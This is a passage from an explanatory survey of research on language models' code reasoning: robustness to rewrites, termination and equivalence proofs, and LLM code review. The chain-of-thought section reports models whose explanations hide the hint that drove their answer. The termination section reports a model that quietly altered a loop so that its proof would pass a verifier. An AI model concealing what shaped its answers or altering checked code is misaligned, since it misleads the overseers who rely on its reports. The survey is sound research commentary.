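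The researchers conclude that the models react to syntax and lack a stable grasp of what programs mean. The 93% is weaker support for this than it looks. Counting the original program and up to two variants of each of the five kinds of rewrite, a model gets up to eleven attempts, and any randomness in its answers will raise the share of programs it gets right at least once. The natural comparison would be eleven attempts at the unchanged program. The drops in the strongest models are harder to dismiss, but they also have other explanations.

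One is contamination, which means that the test problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A model that has memorised an answer will give it when it recognises the problem, and a rewrite can make the problem unrecognisable. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, provide some useful evidence here. They worked with CRUXEval, a public set of short Python functions, and changed the inputs as well as the code:

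| Change | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Code restructured | 76% | 96% |
| Variables renamed | 76% | 98% |
| Same code, new inputs | 80% | 99% |

New inputs to the same code lowered GPT-5.2's score almost as much as the rewrites did, which suggests that its trouble was not with unfamiliar syntax. It was right on all the inputs tried for only 56% of the programs, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Spiess and colleagues reworded only the prompt, asking the model to keep track of types and possible errors, GPT-5.2 again fell from 99% to 76%.

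All of this is consistent with memorisation. If that is the cause, GPT-5.2's real ability under these conditions was between 76% and 80%, and each change only removed the benefit of having seen the benchmark. But this is an inference, and the new prompt also caused some errors, because the model began to predict exceptions for programs that run normally. The commercial models also ran on their default settings and were told to output only the answer, so differences in how much hidden reasoning each one does by default could explain part of the gap between them.

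Gemini 3 Pro's small losses are hard to reconcile with the claim that the strongest models are fragile in general. The two experiments used different prompts and partly different programs, and neither shows which result is more typical. Results for coding agents are similarly uneven. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied rewrites of this kind to real repositories and tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent frameworks. The rewrites affected even the best models, but no ranking of the models by robustness held across both frameworks. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one framework and the most brittle in the other. Because robustness depended so much on the surrounding software, it is hard to treat it as a sign of how well a model understands code.

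Renaming removes information, because a name like `total` shows what the variable is for. People rely on names too. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt reported in 2019 that shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend. Spiess and colleagues replaced names with common ones from unrelated projects, which could also mislead a human reader. So some sensitivity to names is compatible with understanding the code. But these experiments count wrong answers, and a person slowed down by a bad name can still work through the function and get the right answer.

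Misleading comments harmed one model in the simulation study much more than another. Berman and colleagues replaced the comments in each program with comments from a different kind of simulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking switched off, accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after having the chance to run them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was robust to the same change. The older model's verdicts evidently depended on the comments, which have no effect on what a program does, even if its explanations discussed the equations at length.

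### Testing whether the explanation produced the answer

Rewrites show what an answer depends on, but they don't directly test the explanation. Researchers test it by intervention, commonly by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the added sentence has the user say that they think the answer is such-and-such but aren't sure. The experimenters keep the cases in which the model was wrong without the hint, right with it, and never referred to it in its chain of thought. In these cases, the reasoning given for the right answer reads as if the model had worked it out from the question alone.

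In a version of this test for code, a model might first call the broken `largest` function correct. When a user who suspects that it is incorrect asks again, the model changes its verdict and explains that the function fails on lists of negative numbers. The new verdict is right and every statement about the code is true, but the explanation leaves out the user's suspicion, which caused the change.

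This line of work goes back to 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues found that models rationalise answers influenced by a biasing feature of the prompt without acknowledging that feature, as Jia and Mu (2026) recount in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. The same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues truncated, paraphrased or added mistakes to the chain of thought and checked whether the final answer changed. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models varied widely in how much they relied on their reasoning, and larger, more capable models seemed to rely on it less.

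Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the hint test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The rate at which these models disclosed hints they had used was often below 20%. Training that rewarded correct final answers increased disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Such training can also teach a model to rely on hints. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. As training went on, it increasingly followed wrong hints but still rarely mentioned them.

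An explanation can omit a hint and still be accurate, however. In the `largest` example, the user's doubt may have led the model to look harder and find the failure on negative numbers. Its explanation would then report its actual reasoning and omit only what prompted it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, although the usual test counts every such case as unfaithful. There is also evidence that explanations carry real information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour on average, though some explanations misled all of them.

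Altering a step avoids the dispute over omissions. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that led to right answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the model reaches a wrong answer, it has probably followed the corrupted step. If it returns to the right answer without mentioning the error, the written step did not determine the result. The continuation can also point out the error, as a careful reasoner should.

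The outcome depended strongly on difficulty. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, followed the error in only 4% of cases on school-level word problems, 22% on general-knowledge questions and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. When the researchers changed only numbers, the rate rose from 4% on the word problems to 65% on harder multi-step arithmetic. A plausible reading is that a model writes out steps even when it can solve a problem without them, and relies partly on those steps when it can't. If the same is true of code, a model's explanation is least likely to have produced its verdict when the function is easy.

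*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports similar evidence from code generation. Cutting 10% to 30% of the steps from successful chains of thought often made no difference on standard tasks but substantially hurt performance on hard ones. Removing steps gives weaker evidence than altering them, because a step that a model can do without may still be true and may still have played some part in the original answer.

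In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on code. They asked 12 open models to write an execution trace for functions from CRUXEval, listing each variable's value step by step, and then give the output. Next they edited a value in the trace and asked for the output again. Suppose the repaired `largest` function runs on the list [5, 3, 7], so that `best` is 5 after two passes. If someone changes that entry in the trace to 9, the last pass compares 7 with 9 and leaves `best` unchanged, so a model that relies on the trace will answer 9. A model that goes back to the code and the list will answer 7.

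| Model | Output agrees with the model's own trace | Output agrees with the edited trace |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 17% |

The largest Qwen model looks the most consistent but becomes the least consistent when someone edits its trace. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable code models ignore the trace and compute the output from the source code. Telling Qwen3 8B that the trace might have been altered and should take priority made no difference on this task.

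Models can be defended for ignoring a planted error, because the edited trace contradicts the program and a user who wants to know what the program returns is better served by 7 than by 9. This defence doesn't apply to the cases where the model's own trace was wrong and the researchers replaced it with the right one, since the code and the trace then agreed. Models generally followed these corrections less often than they followed planted errors, although the corrected cases were also ones that the model had already found difficult. In the replays by Wang and colleagues, coding agents usually did act on a corrected claim, but a message told them about the correction and asked for a revision.

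There is little evidence of this kind for code. The trace experiment used open models, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off, to predict the output for a single input. This is very different from a leading commercial model reasoning at length and then declaring a function correct for every input. Most of the hint experiments concern mathematics or general questions. Little work has measured how often the explanation given for a correctness verdict is the reasoning that produced it.

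Somov and colleagues found one change that nearly closed the gap. The model passed the trace to an external tool, which computed the output in the model's place. For most models, the answer then followed the edited trace almost as reliably as the original. The stated steps now determine the answer because a program derives it from them, so the change doesn't make the model's own reasoning more faithful.

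## Verdicts on termination and equivalence that models cannot back with proofs

A sceptical user can ask a model to prove its verdict in a form that a program can check. One endless run is enough to show that a program does not terminate, and one input on which two programs give different results is enough to show that they are not equivalent. The opposite verdicts need a proof that covers every input.

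An input on which two programs give different outputs is easy to confirm by running both, provided both finish. An endless run is harder to confirm, because a program still running after an hour may stop a minute later. Evidence that a run is endless must therefore include a reason it never stops, such as the program repeatedly returning to exactly the same state.

### Termination verdicts that rival dedicated tools

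Sultan and colleagues gave five models 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, a yearly competition for verification tools. About two thirds of the programs terminate on all inputs, and the rest run forever on at least one. The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown", and the researchers scored them by the competition's rules:

| Answer | Points |
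|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | -16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | -32 |

The heaviest penalty is for wrongly answering "terminates", a mistake that could let an infinite loop into working software. Under this scoring, a model gains points on average from answering "terminates" only if that answer is right more than 94% of the time (32/34).

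To discourage guessing, the researchers also generated 20 answers per program, drew ten at random, and accepted a verdict only if the ten did not conflict. Otherwise they recorded "unknown".

| Model | Score with one answer | Score with the agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM (an open model from Meta) | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
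| GPT-4o | -5,145 | 546 |

The best possible score was 4,079. The top three tools in the competition were PROTON with 3,685, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. With the rule, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third. Among the models that reason before answering, Qwen gained the most because many of its wrong answers changed from one attempt to the next, and the rule can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

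GPT-5 also recognised non-termination very well. Even without the rule, its F1 score was 0.97 out of 1. This score combines the share of its "does not terminate" verdicts that were right with the share of non-terminating programs it found.

### How a witness describes an endless run

One of the competition programs, with a simpler name for the function that supplies an arbitrary input, is:

```
int i = any_integer();
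while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) {
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

If `i` starts at -3, it rises to 0 and the loop ends. If it starts at -8, it rises to -5 and stays there forever.

Nobody can write out an endless run in full, so the competition asks for a graph that contains a cycle, called a witness automaton. The nodes stand for states of the program. Each edge stands for a line of code that takes the program from one state to the next, and it may carry an assumption, such as `i < 0`. A witness for this program has three parts:

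1. Edges lead from the start, through the line that gives `i` its value, to the top of the loop.
2. An edge labelled with the loop test and the assumption `i < 0` leads into the loop body.
3. An edge leads from the body back to the top of the loop and closes the cycle.

In one attempt, CWM labelled the last edge `i = i + 1`. That graph describes a run that increases `i` on every pass forever, which is impossible because `i` eventually reaches either -5, where the program skips the increment, or 0, where the loop ends. In another attempt, CWM labelled the edge with the loop's closing brace, which describes a pass that leaves `i` unchanged. The program can repeat that pass forever when `i` is -5.

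Sultan and colleagues checked the graph against the program with UAutomizer, which can both produce and validate witnesses. It follows the program along the graph's edges and uses a solver to determine whether an infinite execution can take that path. The model does not have to supply the input that starts the execution. UAutomizer rejects the witness if no such execution exists or if the graph doesn't match the program.

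UAutomizer accepted the witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" verdicts, 40.7% of Claude's, and between 25% and 31% of each of the other three models'.

The models did not have to prove termination, since a bare "terminates" earned the full two points. About 1,527 of the programs terminate, so these verdicts were worth up to 3,054 points before the competition weighted its categories. GPT-5 gave valid witnesses for about 326 programs, worth one point each, so roughly nine tenths of its points came from verdicts without proofs. The winning tool, PROTON, also gives some termination verdicts without proof. Sultan and colleagues write that it detects non-termination soundly but falls back on "high-confidence" checks for termination.

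Memorisation could also produce correct verdicts with invalid witnesses, because the competition publishes its programs with the expected verdicts and a model might remember only the verdicts. The invalid witnesses therefore don't rule out memorisation, although Sultan and colleagues count them as evidence against it. Their better evidence is that reasoning models did no worse on another termination benchmark when the names in the code were anonymised.

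### Whether the witness format is the obstacle

Sultan and colleagues separated formatting errors from content errors to test whether the models understood the loops but struggled with the intricate graph format. Most of the rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, Claude and Qwen made them in around 5% of cases, and CWM in around 25%.

That rules out broken syntax as the main cause, but not other errors in notation. A graph can be well formed and still point to the wrong line of code, even if the model has correctly identified why the loop never ends. The competition also accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, but the researchers used only one, so 41.4% is probably an underestimate.

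They also tried a simpler format, which they call a divergence precondition: a logical condition that describes exactly the inputs on which the program runs forever. For the program above, it is `i <= -5`. People wrote the correct condition for each of 40 short non-terminating programs, and a solver checked whether the model's condition was logically equivalent to theirs. On the same programs, single attempts succeeded at these rates:

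| Model | Condition on inputs | Witness automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 77% |
| CWM | 82% | 75% |

The simpler format raised success rates by seven or eight percentage points. In the old format (right-hand column), all three models did far better on these short programs than on the full set, where Claude's rate was about 40%. The format was the same, so most of that difference must come from the programs. Length may be the reason, since the programs for which GPT-5 gave a valid witness averaged about 4,900 tokens (word fragments), compared with 10,400 for those where its verdict was right but its witness failed. Longer programs are harder to reason about, but they can also require larger graphs, which leave more room for clerical errors. Nobody tried the simpler format on longer programs, so it is unclear which problem causes more of the failures.

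The comparison is also a little unfair to the conditions, because a condition had to cover every diverging input while a witness needed only one endless run. Another of the programs was:

```
while (i >= -5 && i <= 5) {
    if (i > 0) { i = i - 1; }
    if (i < 0) { i = i + 1; }
}
```

CWM gave the condition `i = 0`. The researchers marked this wrong because every starting value from -5 to 5 ends up at 0 and stays there. Yet `i = 0` is enough to disprove termination, and CWM's witness for the same program assumed that `i` is 0 and was valid. On 40 further programs involving products and squares, Claude's success rate fell to 77%. Some of its errors were also conditions that were true but too narrow, and others ignored checks that the program makes before the loop.

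The experiment shows that models can determine more about non-termination than their witnesses suggest, but a correct condition is still not a proof. The researchers could mark the answers because people had already worked out the right ones. Without an answer key, someone would have to prove that the program runs forever whenever `i <= -5`, whereas a validator can check a witness automaton from the program alone.

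### Asking for proofs of termination

In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for the proofs that the earlier study let models leave out. In their system, RAINFALL, a model proposes a ranking function and writes it into the program as assertions, statements that must hold whenever execution reaches them. UAutomizer then tries to prove the assertions. If it fails, the model is shown the reason and can try again, up to five times.

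One of their examples shows how a proposal can look right and fail. The variables `x` and `y` can start with any whole-number values, and the proof ignores the size limits on integers in C:

```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If `y` starts at -3, `x` grows at first, so `x` alone is not a ranking function. But `y` rises on every pass, and once it is positive, `x` falls on every pass. The proof therefore needs two phases. In the first, `-y` falls until it drops below 0, and in the second, `x` falls. In each phase, the falling quantity must be at least 0 whenever a pass begins.

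The model proposed `-y` and `x - 2`, which looks as good as `x` because it falls whenever `x` does. UAutomizer returned a counterexample in which `x` and `y` are both 1. Both quantities are then already -1, but the loop still makes another pass. The model replaced `x - 2` with `x`, which completes the proof.

Li and colleagues also show a candidate in which the model had changed `x = x - y` to `x = x - 1`. The ranking function `x` is valid for the changed program, but that doesn't prove that the original terminates. RAINFALL catches such changes by comparing the submitted code with the original before attempting a proof.

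With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system proved termination for 302 of 358 programs on the first attempt and 333 (93%) after feedback, compared with 311 for a newer version of PROTON. Some of the remaining proposals were valid, but the verifier ran out of time checking them. In one half of the test set, raising the time limit for each check from one minute to ten turned three of the nine failures into proofs.

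Recent models can evidently find termination proofs for many small loops when a verifier checks their attempts. The result is weaker evidence about the programs on which the earlier models' witnesses failed. Li and colleagues restricted their method to programs with a single loop and used only programs known to terminate, while the competition set includes programs that are long, run several threads or use memory in complex ways.

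### Equivalence verdicts and their two kinds of error

To test verdicts on equivalence, researchers need pairs of programs whose relationship they already know. *EquiBench* contains 2,400 such pairs, generated automatically. Half of them are equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows four of its six categories, with the accuracy of the 17 models in the original evaluation of February 2025.

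| Category | How equivalent pairs arise | How non-equivalent pairs arise | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C programs | Remove code that has no effect | Remove code that has an effect | 48% | 69% |
| GPU programs | Compile one computation in two ways | Take two different computations | 52% | 62% |
| Assembly code | Rewrite the code and prove the result equivalent | Rewrite the code so that it fails a test | 66% | 85% |
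| Contest solutions in Python | Take two accepted solutions | Take an accepted and a rejected solution | 67% | 84% |

The other two categories also use contest solutions. One tests renamed variables, the easiest change, where mean accuracy was 76%. The other combines renaming with different algorithms. The labels for the assembly pairs are more reliable because a tool proved those pairs equivalent, whereas two accepted contest solutions have only passed the same tests.

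The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78%. On GPU programs it recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The 90.5% probably overstates its ability, because programs for two different computations may be easy to tell apart. On assembly code, where both programs in a pair derive from the same source, it recognised 99.5% of the non-equivalent pairs and 69.5% of the equivalent ones.

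Sistla and colleagues saw the opposite bias in Gemini, which mostly erred by calling different programs equivalent. The most likely explanation is that models judge partly by how similar the programs look. Many of the Gemini pairs were near copies with one important difference, while equivalent GPU programs can look completely different. In a small experiment that supports this explanation, o3-mini correctly judged two GPU programs equivalent, but it gave the same verdict after the researchers introduced a bug by deleting a line that makes threads wait for one another. After they hinted at the missing synchronisation, it gave the right verdict and correctly explained the bug.

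Some of these weaknesses persisted under further training. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), training a model on formally verified equivalences in Haskell brought little or no improvement on EquiBench's C, GPU and assembly categories.

*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent frontier models on a different set of programs. It chains together pairs of short Java methods, so that the output of one method becomes the input of the next. On single pairs, GPT-5.6-Sol was right 98.8% of the time and Kimi-K3 95.3%. On chains of ten, their accuracy fell to 72.3% and 73.3%.

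Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from equivalent chains. Both models still recognised almost every non-equivalent chain, but their accuracy on equivalent ones fell from above 97% to 46% for one model and 51% for the other. A model can find a difference by noticing one faulty link, while it has to judge all ten correctly to establish equivalence. Ten independent judgments at 97% accuracy would all be right about 74% of the time, so the models did worse than independent errors would predict. Fang and colleagues found that the models increasingly answered "not equivalent" as the chains grew, even for equivalent ones. The study's labels rest on tests, so a few of the chains labelled equivalent could differ.

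A model can also detect that two programs differ without being able to identify the edit responsible. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied one to five small edits to short Python programs, with at most one edit changing the program's behaviour. Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly for 94.7% of the pairs, but when asked which edit caused a difference, it answered correctly in only 54.4% of cases. The strongest models did well on both questions. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 98.2% and 97.1%.

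### What a certificate of equivalence would contain

None of these three benchmarks requires a model to support a "not equivalent" verdict with an input on which the two programs behave differently. If Fang and colleagues had required one, the false alarms on long chains would have been easy to spot, because no such input exists for an equivalent pair.

A certificate for "equivalent" has to connect the two programs on every input. One way is to match points in one program with points in the other and state a relation between their variables. For example, the repaired `largest` function sets `best` to the first element and starts its loop at `i = 0`, so its first pass compares the first element with itself. A slightly faster version could start at `i = 1`. The certificate would match the start of the faster version's loop with the point after the first pass of the original, and state that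 `i` and `best` have the same values in both. It then has to show the following:

- The relation holds at the matched point. In both versions, `i` is 1 and `best` is the first element.
- Each further pass preserves it. Both loops have the same body, so equal values stay equal.
- It gives equal results at exit. Both loops have the same test, so they stop together and return the same `best`.

The certificate must also cover termination, because two programs are not equivalent if one returns an answer where the other runs forever. Here the ranking function `n - i` proves that both terminate.

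Some equivalent functions don't run in step like this. On [5, 3, 7], a version that reads the list from right to left has `best` equal to 7 from the start, while the original reaches 7 only at the end. The equivalence proof can then use the specification. Postconditions A and B together allow only one answer, so if both functions always terminate and satisfy A and B, they return the same number. The certificate then consists of two correctness proofs and a short lemma that the answer is unique.

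*Racer* (2026) describes a mechanical check for GPU programs that needs no explanation from a model. The tool runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers and compares every cell of every output. It reports "equivalent" only if all the differences simplify to zero, and it fails the pair if any cell provably differs. In one example, two programs do the same arithmetic on pairs of elements, but one pairs neighbouring elements while the other pairs each element in the first half with its counterpart in the second. Each check uses one launch configuration, meaning one arrangement of the threads that run the program, so "equivalent" covers all input values for that configuration but not necessarily for others.

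## Asking another model, or requiring a fixed form of argument

Outside special cases such as GPU programs, programmers rarely have a mechanical check of equivalence or correctness for their code. They can instead ask a model to review the code against its description, or require the model that gives the verdict to set out its argument in a fixed form. Both methods take little effort and work on any code, but the check is also text from a language model and can contain false steps.

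### Reviewing code against a description

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on over 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Each task had a description, a correct program and a buggy one. The models were shown the description and one of the programs, and had to judge whether the code met the requirement without being able to run it. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a brief explanation. The third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

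The table shows the results on HumanEval. Each cell gives the rate of false rejections, then the rate of false acceptances.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |
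| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, but the third prompt produced more false rejections than the first for every model on every benchmark. For GPT-4o, the stricter review caught too few additional bugs to justify the extra false rejections. On HumanEval, the longest prompt removed four false acceptances and added 77 false rejections.

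All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so the wording of the request must have changed the verdict, at least in a model like GPT-4o that doesn't reason before answering. The longest prompt includes instructions to follow after a "no" but none for a "yes", which may suggest that there is an error to find. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a longer prompt may signal a different standard of review.

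In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tried prompts that put the analysis before the verdict. One prompt has the model describe what the program should do, then what it actually does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 52% when asked only for a verdict and 11% when the prompt demanded a fix. But the study included no buggy programs, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

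These rates are not very stable. When asked for a bare verdict, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26% in the second. The later paper contains two sets of results for the longest prompt, and Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval is 36% in one and 46% in the other. Some rejections may be justified, because a short description can allow more than one reading and the "correct" program follows only one.

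Jin and Chen sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of cases, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In 14%, it added a requirement that is not in the description. A reviewer would do the same by rejecting the repaired `largest` function for crashing on an empty list, since the precondition rules out empty lists. In another 13%, the model claimed a boundary mistake, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and in 12% it misread the description.

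They also had GPT-4o compare each verdict with its explanation, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in its own answers, and in 93% of these the verdict was "no" but the explanation described the code as correct. Most of Gemini's 147 contradictions were a "yes" followed by a description of a fault. Contradictions were rare, since each model gave more than 2,800 answers to the two prompts that ask for explanations. But the absence of a contradiction is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because an invented logic error is consistent with a "no".

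When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations described the symptom correctly in over 90% of cases but matched the labelled type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark. The lower figures probably understate how well the models diagnosed the bugs. In the paper's example, a function that counts digits stops when the remaining number is 12 instead of 0. The model identifies the faulty condition and gives the correct one, but the grader counts a mismatch because the model called the bug "missing logic" and the label is "value misuse".

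To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen use the model's proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, a filter runs the original and fixed programs on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes.

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "yes".
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also changes the verdict to "yes".
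- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, at most twice.

Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while no model's false acceptances rose by more than 2.5 points on any benchmark. Most of this improvement comes from the tests, since the correct programs come from the same benchmarks and should pass them. Someone who has such tests could run them on the code without asking a model. The filter only acts on rejections, so it can't correct a false acceptance.

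Apart from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the five models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and newer models do not always lean towards rejection. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, two newer open models, accepted nearly every patch they reviewed, good or bad. Sistla and colleagues had seen the same leniency when Gemini compared pairs of programs. Whether a model errs towards accepting or rejecting seems to depend as much on the task and the prompt as on the model.

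A reviewer can also choose among several candidates instead of judging one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among patches from three different models for each of 500 real software issues. Its choices solved 78.2% of the issues. Always taking the patch from Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, would have solved 76.8%, and perfect choices would have solved 84.4%, so the reviewer achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain over using Opus alone.

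### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

A second review helps only if it catches what the first one missed. If two models each overlook 30% of bugs, together they miss 9% when their oversights are independent, but still 30% when they overlook the same bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family overlook nearly the same bugs because they share training data and design. It adds that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself.

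Programs that models write tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models and three programming languages in total. The 48 programs that passed a first round of 200 tests then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

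Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. With an allowed radius of 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A reviewing model that made the same geometry mistake would approve all of these programs.

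Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models and 224 contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 24% when all five came from one model. Some shared failures are unavoidable, because a hard test can defeat programs with different bugs. But the researchers inspected the faults by hand and found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which explanations of correctness tend to leave out.

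Voting still helped in both experiments. In the missile experiment, a single program failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, while a vote among three failed on an average of 131. A second opinion is less useful when some errors are shared, but it still helps.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would explain part of this. But the agreement was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model that marked other models' answers also overrated those weaker than itself, because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

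These studies compare what models write or answer, but a model might notice a mistake in review that it would make as an author. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 57%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The data also have problems. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run after failing to confirm where its contents came from. Even so, these reviewers missed over 40% of the errors despite being much newer than those in the HumanEval comparison.

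Using different formal languages may slightly reduce how often models make the same error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined pairs of wrong formal specifications that models had written for the same task. On one benchmark, 10.1% of the pairs had the same wrong meaning when both specifications were in the same language, compared with 5.7% when they were in different languages. On the other, the rate fell from 25.2% to 21.9%.

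Shared errors are easy to confuse with favouritism towards a model's own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections of constraints for stories. They showed no preference for their own selections when these were unlabelled, but they gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own. Hiding the author would remove that bias, but it would not help with the pattern in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), where models favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they had done badly. A model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to notice that its solution is wrong. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced the effect.

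### A template for arguments about patches

A fixed form of argument doesn't depend on a second model. It aims to make the first model gather evidence before it reaches a verdict. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave agents two patches for the same bug and asked whether they were equivalent. The agents could search and read the repository but could not run its code or tests. Their prompt contained a template with five parts:

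1. **Definition.** Two patches are equivalent if every test in the repository's test suite has the same outcome with both.
2. **Premises.** Patch 1 changes certain files in a certain way, patch 2 does likewise, and the tests check a certain behaviour.
3. **Traces.** For each relevant test, the agent states whether it will pass or fail with each patch, and follows the path through the code that leads to that outcome.
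4. **Counterexample.** The agent names a test whose outcome differs, or argues that no such test exists.
5. **Conclusion.** The agent applies the definition to the outcomes.

This is weaker than requiring identical outputs on all inputs, since two patches that differ only in behavior the tests don't cover count as equivalent. But it let the researchers establish the right answer by running the tests.

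Their main example comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A method named `y` should return the last two digits of a year, but it went wrong for years before 1000. One patch changed the method to this:

```
def y(self):
    return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

The other changed it to this:

```
def y(self):
    return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

An agent without the template judged the patches equivalent. It reasoned that for the year 476, `format(476, "04d")` pads the number to "0476", whose last two characters are "76", and that the second patch also gives "76" because 476 % 100 is 76.

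This would be right for Python's built-in `format`, but the code calls a different function. Django's file `dateformat.py` defines its own `format` near the end, and Python looks for a name in the current module before it checks the built-ins. Django's function expects a date and a string of codes, in which `d` stands for the day of the month. Given the number 476, it tries to read a day attribute that numbers don't have, and the program crashes. The first patch therefore fails the test for years before 1000, while the second passes.

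With the template, the agent searched the file for a definition of `format`, found it at line 340, and named the test that would fail. It avoided a false guess about library code, which is the third class of error that Sistla and colleagues described. The agent's printed argument has a heading for method definitions that the published template lacks, so this run may have used a more specific prompt.

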